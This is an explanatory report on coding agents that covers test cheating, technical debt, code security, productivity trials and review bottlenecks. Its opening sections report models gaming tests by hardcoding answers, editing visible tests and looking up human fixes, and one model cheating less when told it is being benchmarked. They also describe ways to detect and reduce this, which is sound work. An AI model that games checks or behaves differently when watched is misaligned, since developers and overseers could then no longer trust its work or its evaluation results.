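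A model may also cheat less when it can tell that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, developers could see more cheating from Fable 5.2 in ordinary work than a benchmark suggests.

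#### What reduces it

Hidden tests make the simplest tricks useless. Suppose the grader for the date fix also runs this test, which the agent can't see:

```python
def test_winter_booking():
    booking = make_booking("2026-06-09 21:00 UTC", venue="Auckland")
    assert booking_date(booking) == "10 June 2026"
```

The hardcoded version returns 4 March and fails. Editing the visible test doesn't help either, because the grader uses its own copy.

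Agents also have to be kept from looking up the answer. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup in which researchers block network access and delete all project history after the date of the issue, since it contains the human fix. FrontierCode 1.1 allows internet access but gives a score of zero to runs in which the agent looked up a solution. Such measures work in other settings too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* measured reward hacking rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models and found that closing loopholes in the environment lowered them.

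Hidden tests are less useful for detecting cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting it on programming problems. A model that read the agent's solution was very good at spotting clear cases, and adding hidden tests helped very little. A hidden test can fail because the agent cheated or because it made an honest mistake, but anyone who reads the line that returns "04 March 2026" can see that it's a cheat.

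An instruction not to cheat works better on some models than others. On the impossible coding problems, it cut Claude Mythos Preview's cheating rate from 37.5% to 20%, but Opus 4.6's only from 45% to 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24%).

In an ordinary project, the agent can read every test in the repository, so a test is hidden only if somebody deliberately keeps it out. The developer of the tennis site could write the June test after the agent has finished, which takes a minute or two. It also helps to read any changes to existing tests before the rest of the diff. If the agent has changed an expected date from 4 March to 3 March, the developer doesn't need to read the rest.

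## How does agent-written code hold up after it is merged?

A change can pass every test and satisfy a careful maintainer but still take up the team's time months later. It may repeat existing logic, or add so many special cases to a function that nobody understands it any more. It may also contain a security hole, or a fault that appears only when customers use the site. Technical debt is the term for shortcuts that make later work slower or riskier.

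The evidence on whether agents add technical debt is mixed. In the most careful comparisons, developers don't rewrite agents' code sooner than human code. But agents often write new code where they could have reused existing code, and projects that adopt agents become more complex. Agents' code is weakest on security. In a test built from real vulnerabilities, the best agent wrote code that was both working and secure for only a quarter of the tasks.

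### What researchers measure

- Duplication is the share of code that repeats logic found elsewhere in the project, either word for word or in different words.
- Complexity usually means the number of separate routes through a function. A function with no decisions scores 1, and each "if" or loop adds 1.
- Static-analysis warnings come from programs that read code without running it and flag suspicious patterns, such as a name that nobody has defined.
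- Survival is how long a line stays in the project before someone changes or deletes it.
- The vulnerability rate is the share of programs or changes with a security hole. Researchers often measure it by attacking the finished program.

The first three measure the risk of problems rather than actual problems. Survival is harder to interpret, because people change good code to add features and leave bad code alone when they're afraid to change it.

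### How one fix becomes three

Suppose the tennis site charges $20 an hour for a court and works out the price like this:

```python
bookings/prices.py
  def price(booking):
      hours = (booking.ends_at - booking.starts_at).seconds // 3600
      return hours * booking.court.hourly_rate
```

The "//" sign divides and drops the remainder, so a 90-minute booking costs $20 instead of $30. Nobody has noticed, because nearly everyone books for an hour. One agent then builds an invoice page and another builds refunds for rain. Both could call this function, but each writes its own version:

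```python
invoices/totals.py
  def invoice_total(booking):
      length = booking.ends_at - booking.starts_at
      return length.seconds // 3600 * booking.court.hourly_rate

refunds/rain.py
  def rain_refund(booking):
      start, end = booking.starts_at, booking.ends_at
      return booking.court.hourly_rate * ((end - start).seconds // 3600)
```

When the club's treasurer spots the undercharging, a developer corrects "price" by changing "//" to "/". A customer who books 90 minutes now pays $30, receives an invoice for $20 and gets only $20 back if it rains. The team has to make the same fix in two more places, and a search for the name "price" finds neither. If both agents had written "return price(booking)", one fix would have been enough.

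### Do agents repeat more code than people?

Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for copies like these in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project. They used a model that can recognise similar functions even when the wording differs, and scored each pull request by the similarity between its most redundant new function and the closest existing one. The scores averaged 0.287 for agents' pull requests and 0.153 for people's. In a wider set of Python projects, agents and people added about the same number of lines with similar complexity, and reviewers didn't seem to mind the redundancy.

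The redundancy result comes from a single project, crewAI, and the choice of tasks may have influenced it. The score depends on the worst function in each change, so a change with many new functions has more chances to score high. If crewAI's developers gave agents the new features and kept the small repairs for themselves, agents would look worse even if they reused code as well as the developers did.

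GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns that duplicated logic can also spread, because agents treat it as an example to follow and copy it again. GitHub, which sells an agent and an AI reviewer, gives no figures for this. It advises reviewers to search for an existing equivalent whenever a change adds a helper function, and to require the author to combine the two before merging.

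### Projects before and after they adopt agents

Researchers also follow whole projects. They measure how a project changes after it adopts an AI tool and subtract the change over the same period in projects that hadn't adopted it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) did this for Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) did it for coding agents, and separated projects with no earlier sign of AI tools from those that already used AI editors. In the table, "unclear" means the change wasn't statistically significant.

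| Measure | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI tools | Agents, after AI editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | unclear |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | unclear |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Duplicated lines | unclear | unclear | unclear |

Cursor's boost to output lasted only two months, but the extra warnings and complexity persisted. In projects that moved from AI editors to agents, complexity rose without any clear increase in output. Code growth alone doesn't explain the added complexity, because the analysis adjusted for code size.

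Neither study found a clear rise in duplication, which seems to contradict Huang and colleagues. But both counted duplicated lines, a measure that can miss a copy like the refund function, which does the same job with different code.

Projects also choose when to adopt a tool. A team that starts using an agent in the same month it begins an ambitious new feature would probably see complexity rise even without the agent.

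Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined individual changes instead. They ran static-analysis tools on the code before and after each of 302,600 commits that AI tools had written or helped to write. Between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one issue, depending on the AI tool. About 89% of the issues were code smells, signs of code that is hard to maintain. Of the issues they tracked, 22.7% were still in the project's latest version. These figures don't show whether people do better without AI, because all the commits involved AI.

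Some of the issues were real bugs. In Intel's librealsense project, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, which caused an error when the script ran. A maintainer fixed it three weeks later.

Agents also fix faults, refactor code and write tests. In another project in the same study, Copilot wrote a line that could have let an attacker run commands on the server, and a later commit made with Copilot's help removed the risk. Firm-level data show no significant rise in bug reports, but they are too noisy to rule out a moderate one.

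### How long do agents' lines survive?

GitClear, which sells code analytics, raised the concern that AI-written code is disposable. It reported that a growing share of lines was being reverted or updated within two weeks as coding assistants spread.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects, from the merge until the end of 2025. On average, later commits changed 34.5% of the lines in a human pull request, 38.0% in one by Devin, and 24.1% in one by an agent that works under closer supervision, mainly Copilot or Codex. Within the same project, lines from the supervised agents were changed at a rate 24% lower than human lines, while Devin's lines showed no clear difference from human ones.

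These figures give every pull request equal weight. If every line counts equally instead, a few huge pull requests dominate the result, and neither group differs significantly from people. The researchers give the example of 100 pull requests, where one adds 10,000 lines that someone soon reformats and the other 99 add ten lines each that nobody touches. Then 91% of the lines have changed, but only 1% of the pull requests.

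Other studies have reached different conclusions, and *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), by the same three researchers, examines why. They reran the comparison in 88 ways. The result for supervised agents held up well. For Devin, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects suggested that its code changed sooner than human code, but only three did after the researchers accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together.

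It's also unclear whether agents' code needs more bug fixes. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* summarises a study by Xia and Miller, which found that agents' lines survived about as long as human lines but were changed more often because of a bug. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data, the bug-fix result depended on how they separated bug fixes from other commits. Simple keyword searches are especially unreliable. For example, a search for "auth" to find security work also matches "Co-authored-by", a label that often marks an agent's commits.

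Even reliable data showing that agent-written code survives would be weak evidence of its quality. Teams may give agents routine, isolated tasks where the code would rarely need changes no matter who wrote it. Faulty code can also survive because nobody corrects it, as with the two wrong price functions that the developer forgot to fix on the tennis site.

### When an agent has to extend its own code

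Benchmarks can avoid this problem by giving every agent the same tasks. SlopCodeBench, in which agents extend their own programs step by step, has 36 problems with 196 steps in total. It measures two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with a complexity above 10. Each function gets a weight:

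weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

Suppose a program has one function of 25 lines with a complexity of 12, and four functions of 9 lines with a complexity of 2. The large function weighs 12 × 5 = 60 and the small ones weigh 2 × 3 = 6 each, so erosion is 60 ÷ 84, or about 71%.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none completed every step of any problem. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding cases to its main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240.

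*SlopCode Bench*, a results page from Snorkel AI, which funds the benchmark, includes newer models. The table shows each model at its highest listed effort setting. "All tests" is the share of steps at which the program passed every test so far, and "core tests" is the share at which it passed the tests of behaviour described in the specification. The last row gives the average for 473 open-source Python projects from Orlanski and colleagues' paper.

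| Model | All tests | Core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 65.8% | 76% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 49% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.3% | 70.9% | 66% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 72.5% | 47% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.8% | 71.9% | 50% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 69.4% | 56% | 16% |
| Open-source projects | – | – | 34% | 19% |

The newest models write less redundant code, and GPT-6 Astra's verbosity is below the average for the open-source projects. They still concentrate complexity in a few large functions. The share of steps with every test passing has barely changed, partly because one early mistake can make every later step fail. The comparison with open-source projects is rough, since the agents wrote small new programs while many of those projects are large and established.

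Asking for cleaner code helps, but it can make the agent pass all the tests less often. When the prompt listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of steps at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the models that Orlanski and colleagues tested this way, the code generally started cleaner but got worse about as fast as it did without the added instructions.

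*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined why duplicates appear by giving agents 75 chains of five tasks in existing Python projects. The agents opened at least 98.9% of their own relevant earlier functions but called only 67% to 86% of them in the new code, so they had usually seen the functions they didn't reuse.

The share of chains containing a rewritten copy of an existing function rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% by the fifth, while pass rates barely changed. These figures are cumulative, and the rise reflects a fairly steady rate of duplication rather than a sharply worsening one. If 13.8% of chains gained a duplicate at every task, independently of earlier tasks, about 52% would have one by the fifth (1 − 0.862^5).

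Developers report trouble understanding and debugging code from agents. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covers a survey that found the main bottleneck had moved from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Undo, which commissioned the survey, sells debugging tools and so benefits from that finding.

### Is the code secure?

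Insecure code can work for everyone who uses it as intended. For example, an agent might add a page to the tennis site that shows booking 1042 at an address ending in "/bookings/1042". Customers see their bookings and the tests pass. But anyone who changes the number to 1043 sees another customer's name and phone number, because the request to the agent didn't specify who may view a booking.

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 vulnerabilities from real projects and removed the code around them. They then had agents rewrite a function, a file or a larger part of the project from a description that never mentions security. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether it withstood attacks. The six agents' code worked on 74% to 91% of the 450 tasks, but it both worked and withstood attacks on only 16% to 25%. Claude Fable 5 did best.

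The benchmark consists entirely of places where a real project had a vulnerability, and the researchers favoured difficult ones, so the result doesn't mean that three-quarters of agents' everyday code is insecure. By the same standard, the original developers failed every task at least once. Some of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which helped write the tests and was also evaluated, but it ranked in the middle.

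Agents did best on memory errors, which they avoided in 34% of attempts. The defence against these is a check inside the code they are writing, such as whether a list is long enough. They almost never prevented a program from revealing data it should withhold. Preventing that depends on a policy that nobody had stated, as with the bookings page.

#### Are newer models safer?

Newer models are safer overall, but an upgrade can bring back old mistakes. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models from seven families on writing short functions and measured the share of functions that worked but failed a security test. Every family had reduced this share by its newest version on at least one of the two main measures, but none had eliminated it. With one attempt per task, the share among the newest flagship models ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6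 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote code with integer overflow, an arithmetic error that Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost always avoided. Cheaper models also wrote less secure code than their flagship counterparts in eight of the nine comparisons with a significant difference. These models answered a prompt without the tools that let an agent test its work.

#### What helps?

Asking for secure code helps a lot with some models. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to each task, asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The share of tasks with working, secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 21.3% to 38.2% for GLM-5.3, but only from 18.0% to 19.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The reminder barely affected how often the code worked, so it's worth including. But it did little to help with the unstated policies. For the bookings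 page, the developer should state the rule explicitly: "Only the customer who made a booking may see it."

Fixing old vulnerabilities also protects new code, because agents copy them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in real C and C++ projects and varied only the security of similar code nearby. The share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when that code was insecure. In a second experiment, where agents built separate web applications beside existing ones, the share was only 3.4 points lower with insecure applications present than with none.

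Agents can often spot these mistakes afterwards. When the researchers asked agents to review the vulnerable code they had written, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. A separate security review is therefore a useful and inexpensive second step. However, the test used only code with a known flaw, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a review would raise.

Static-analysis scanners catch only some security holes. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an experiment on early Copilot code in which the scanner CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18% of samples, while people found it in 74%. A scanner also can't check whether the right people can see a booking unless someone gives it a rule for who should have access.

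A library that blocks unsafe settings can prevent a mistake. Santos de Moura and colleagues had models write code to check signed login tokens. Among the programs that worked, 73% of those in Go were insecure, mostly because they checked the signature with whatever method the token specified. In Python the figure was 4%, because the library requires the programmer to specify the method before it reads a token.

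## Does handing a task to an agent save the developer time?

An agent can write in minutes what would take a person an hour, but the developer still has to describe the task, wait, check the result and correct it. Delegating saves time only if all of that takes less time than writing the code by hand.

Suppose two changes to the tennis site would each take the developer an hour to write and test by hand. The first adds a monthly report of each court's income, which the developer can check against the treasurer's figures in ten minutes. The second retries failed card payments. A mistake could charge a customer twice, so the developer has to read every line and work out what happens if the payment company replies late. A developer writing the code by hand would work that out while writing it.

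| Minutes | Income report | Payment retry |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the task | 5 | 5 |
| Wait | 10 | 10 |
| Check the result | 10 | 50 |
| Correct it | 10 | 10 |
| Total with an agent | 35 | 75 |
| Total by hand | 60 | 60 |

Delegating the report saves 25 minutes, but the payment change takes 15 minutes longer when delegated. Even if the developer does something else during the ten-minute wait, the payment change takes 65 minutes of their time.

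Failed attempts reduce the time saved. If the developer spends 25 minutes describing, waiting for and checking the report, finds it unusable and then writes it by hand, the total is 85 minutes. If that happens one time in five, delegating takes 45 minutes on average. If it happens half the time, the average is 60 minutes, the same as writing the report by hand from the start.

### The early-2025 trial

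These figures are invented. To get real ones, researchers have to time people working with and without AI, as METR did between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

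Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers a 38% cut.

The developers' forecasts for tasks with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times, so they could usually tell a long task from a short one. But they misjudged how AI would affect the time a task took.

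Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. They were also idle slightly more of the time. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they often spent time checking a suggestion without getting any code from it.

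The setting was also hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, some of them unwritten. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well. Becker and colleagues thought AI might still save a lot of time in small new projects or unfamiliar code.

The 19% figure is now history, since the agents of 2026 can complete far longer tasks than the models in this trial could.

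### Why the follow-up was unreliable

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, and 57 developers submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026), published in February, reports results separately for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and the 47 new ones.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
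| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. For the returning developers, the data are compatible with AI saving more than a third of their time or slowing them down a little.

METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because the trial was missing some developers and tasks. More developers than before refused to take part, since they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

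Holding back a single task like that can hide most of the benefit. Suppose AI cuts four of a developer's tasks from 100 minutes to 95 each, and a fifth from twenty hours to two. If the developer submits only the first four, the trial measures a saving of 5%, even though AI cuts the total time across all five by 69%. This example is extreme, and METR says the missing people and tasks were a minority, which limits the bias.

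Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken. If an agent works for 40 minutes while the developer fixes something else, the developer could report 40 minutes or only the five they spent prompting and checking.

METR concluded that developers were probably getting more of a speed-up in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial was very weak evidence of how much.

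### Doing tasks faster and getting more value

AI also changes which tasks people choose, so a question like "How much faster are you with AI?" has more than one correct answer. In a May 2026 note, METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day. Without AI, a document and a pull request each take an hour, and the engineer does four of each. With AI, a pull request takes half an hour, and the engineer switches to four documents and eight pull requests.

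- The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a speed-up of 1.33 times.
- The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a speed-up of 1.5 times.
- The gain in value is somewhere in between. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises by a factor of 1.41.

The gaps widen as AI gets faster. If a pull request takes five hours by hand and one with AI, the speed-up is 1.67 times on the work an engineer did before AI and 3 times on the work they do now, while the value of their work rises by a factor of 2.24. The engineer can truthfully say, "My work would take three times as long without AI," although the value of that work has not tripled. METR calls work a "Cadillac task" when someone does it only because AI has made it quick and it adds much less value than the time saved would suggest.

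A survey found the same pattern. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. For value, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and people who find AI useful may have been more likely to respond. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public work by only two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

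Estimates based on finished work have the same problem. Epoch AI had models estimate how long the changes in OpenAI's Codex repository would take an experienced engineer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's changes amounted to more than 24 hours of such work. But without AI, the contributor might never have started some of those changes. Partly for this reason, METR treated the time savings in its February 2026 analysis of its own staff's Claude Code sessions as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

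In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa tries to infer individual productivity from output. Kwa argues that if Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code, then under standard economic assumptions the productivity gain for individual researchers is more than a factor of two. The estimate could be wrong if those assumptions don't hold.

### Two models on one task

Giving everyone in a trial the same task avoids the problem of people choosing their own. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this kind, in which Bravansky and Mahamud randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) an existing model. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group had achieved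 in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. Because everyone had the same task, participants also couldn't hold back the tasks that suited AI best.

However, we can't tell from the pilot how much time either model saves compared with working by hand. Fable 5 would cut the time to a little over half if Opus 4.6 makes no difference to a person's speed, and to a little over a quarter if Opus 4.6 already halves the time. The 1.8 figure also comes from a single task that, like the income report and unlike the payment retry, is unusually easy to check, because anyone can run the script and see how long it takes. The result may not apply to work where checking takes up most of the time.

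*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) found no clear benefit from access to Fable 5 in ordinary work. The study followed 297 developers who had been using the model when a US export control directive cut off access for 19 days in June 2026. Most of them switched to Claude Opus 4.8. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5 (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), after adjusting for changes among developers who never used it. They opened about as many pull requests during the suspension as before or after it.

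Hua's result doesn't contradict the pilot, because the study compares two models that are closer in ability and measures merged work rather than hours. A developer who finished the same pull requests in less time would look no more productive. There was also little room for improvement, since these developers already had about 93% of their pull requests merged within a week. Developers had merged 95% of their own pull requests in a sample of 2,019 from the study.

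### What can one developer expect?

None of these studies measures how much time a current agent saves a developer compared with working without AI. Agents probably save time on many tasks, especially those that are quick to check, but neither the trials nor developers' self-reports support a specific figure.

A developer estimating time saved has to imagine doing the same work without AI. METR knows of only one study that compared such estimates with measured times for the same people. In that study, METR's own early-2025 trial, the estimates were off by about 40 percentage points. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of the wider research, found that positive results about coding assistants were strongest in studies that relied on people's perceptions. Objective measurements and statistical tests produced more neutral and negative results.

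Self-reports can also leave out some of the time and effort that agents add. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study, asked engineers how many hours their own agent had saved or lost them. Their answers didn't include time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material, and had almost no relation to how mentally tiring they found the work. One engineer wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired". About 31% of agent users said agents had increased their mental load, and 51% said agents had reduced it.

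Some of the time saved may be lost later, when someone has to change code they never properly understood. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code. When both groups then had to extend their games with only the chatbot, the agent group did little better than the chatbot group. The study used GPT-4.1, an old model. A developer at work could also usually ask an agent to extend the code, but would still have to check the changes, which is harder in unfamiliar code.

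Developers can't easily settle the question by timing themselves. Even with 246 tasks, METR's first trial had a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Developers can more easily record how long each kind of check takes. In the example at the start, describing the task, waiting for the agent and correcting its work take 25 minutes, so delegating an hour's work saves time only if the check takes less than 35 minutes.

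## Why has code review become the bottleneck?

Even when an agent saves its user time, the company may not ship much more software, because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose a change takes six hours of people's time, two to write the code and four to agree what to build, review, test and release. If an agent doubles the speed of writing, the change takes five hours, so the team can deliver only 20% more (6 ÷ 5 = 1.2). Even if the agent wrote the code instantly, the other four hours would remain, so the team could deliver at most 50% more (6 ÷ 4 = 1.5).

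A third is a realistic share. The consultancy Bain puts writing and testing code at roughly 25% to 35% of software development, according to *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. At those shares, doubling the speed of writing and testing makes the whole process 14% to 21% faster.

### How a little more work makes a long queue

That arithmetic holds only if the other steps take as long as before. But review can get slower because more changes are waiting for the same reviewers.

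Suppose a company's reviewers can do 25 reviews a week. Developers submit 15 new pull requests a week, and reviewers send back 13% of what they read. Each of those returns for another review, and 13% of the returning ones come back again, so the reviewers have 15 ÷ 0.87 = 17.2 reviews to do. If pull requests arrive at random and the length of a review varies a lot, a standard formula gives the average time for one pass through review, including the wait:

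time per pass = 1 ÷ (reviews the team can do − reviews it has to do)

Here that is 1 ÷ (25 − 17.2), or about 0.13 weeks. The table shows what happens if developers submit 23% more pull requests, if reviewers send back 25% of them instead of 13%, or both. The hours assume a 40-hour week.

| Situation | Reviews to do per week | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 17.2 | 0.13 weeks (5 hours) |
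| 23% more pull requests | 21.2 | 0.26 weeks (11 hours) |
| 25% sent back | 20.0 | 0.20 weeks (8 hours) |
| Both | 24.6 | 2.5 weeks (100 hours) |

Either change alone adds a few hours, but together they add more than two weeks, because the reviewers' spare capacity falls from 7.8 reviews a week to 0.4. The team needs that capacity to catch up after a busy few days.

The example is only illustrative, since a real team would notice the queue and move people to review long before the average reached 2.5 weeks. Five more reviews a week would cut the time per pass to less than a working day.

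### How much of the extra code gets finished?

Some companies say they have reached this point. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a team at Google whose bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Chen and Stratton studied how common this is, using data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. The data cover coding on GitHub, tasks in the issue tracker Jira, meetings, and the use of AI tools. The August 2026 version of the study includes about 300 million events from 700,000 workers.

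Chen and Stratton used staggered difference-in-differences, as did the study of projects that adopted Cursor. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March, and its monthly pull requests rise from 100 to 140 by the summer. Over the same months, a similar firm without agents goes from 100 to 110. The estimated effect of agents is the first firm's increase minus the second's, or 30 more pull requests a month. The method is "staggered" because firms adopt at different times, so a firm that adopts in September can serve as a comparison until then.

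The estimate is right only if the two firms would have grown similarly without agents. Chen and Stratton think this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and trial runs delay purchases much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with growth. The timing of adoption could still skew the result, as in the Cursor study.

A newer version of the study came out in November. The November figures below come from a newsletter article about it, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). The table shows the estimated effects of adopting agents.

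| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Time to approve a pull request | longer | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | more | +38.6% |
| Jira issues resolved | no clear change | +13.7% (borderline) |

Firms resolve a Jira issue once the code is in use, so the last row measures finished work. In both versions, it rose much less than the number of pull requests. Chen and Stratton checked whether the issues had become bigger, which would hide a gain. They trained a model to predict how long an issue would take an engineer to resolve, and the average prediction didn't change.

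The August data ruled out a rise in resolved issues of more than 12%, but the November estimate is 13.7%. The November version has five more months of data, so firms may be starting to finish more work with agents. However, it also covers a different number of firms, and an estimate this close to the borderline could still be due to chance.

Earlier coding assistants had smaller effects. In the August version, they raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant.

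In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

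| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits, the main measure of coding activity in the study, rose by 180%, but projects rose by 50% and releases by 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate how easily one can replace the other, a quantity called the elasticity of substitution, at 0.25. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort. If code and human effort have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

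output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

When code and effort are both 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output to 1.21. Ten times as much code raises it to 1.26, and no amount of code can raise it above that. This example assumes equal weights, but output has a similar ceiling for any weights.

Review can't explain all of the shrinkage that Demirer and colleagues found. Lines of code rose 17-fold and pull requests only 2.5-fold, and most of that difference arises before review begins. Agents may write longer code for the same feature, or developers may throw much of it away. Releases are also an imperfect measure of finished work, since a team that releases monthly will still have twelve releases a year even if each contains twice as much work.

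Releasing software doesn't mean that anyone uses it, either. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has generally increased since mid-2025, though it changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

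### How companies respond

In the November version of Chen and Stratton's study, firms moved people from writing code to checking it. Woodruff reports estimates of a 22.7% fall in coding labour and a 43.4% rise in review labour. This shift probably explains why delays at these firms were much milder than in the queue example. With 35.7% more pull requests and a quarter of them sent back, the example team would need to do 27 reviews a week but could do only 25, so its queue would grow indefinitely.

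Reviews also became more demanding. According to Woodruff, changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the active part of the review took 58.5% longer. About 79% of firms had adopted AI reviewers, but people still did most of the reviewing. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, which suggests that reviewers were catching many of the extra mistakes. However, the study has no data on outages, and a serious outage can leave a firm's count of bug reports almost unchanged.

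The review work hasn't led to a clear change in hiring. The August version of Chen and Stratton rules out a fall in total employment of more than 2.9%. Its estimate for engineers is less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so the average firm could have lost one engineer in eight without the study detecting it.

Hiring would do little to shorten the review queue at first, because reviewers need to know the code. In the November data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. A newcomer can start directing agents within days but may need months to learn a payment system well enough to approve changes to it. Agents could make the shortage of reviewers worse, because developers used to learn code by writing it. If agents write most of it, fewer people may know it well enough to review the next change.

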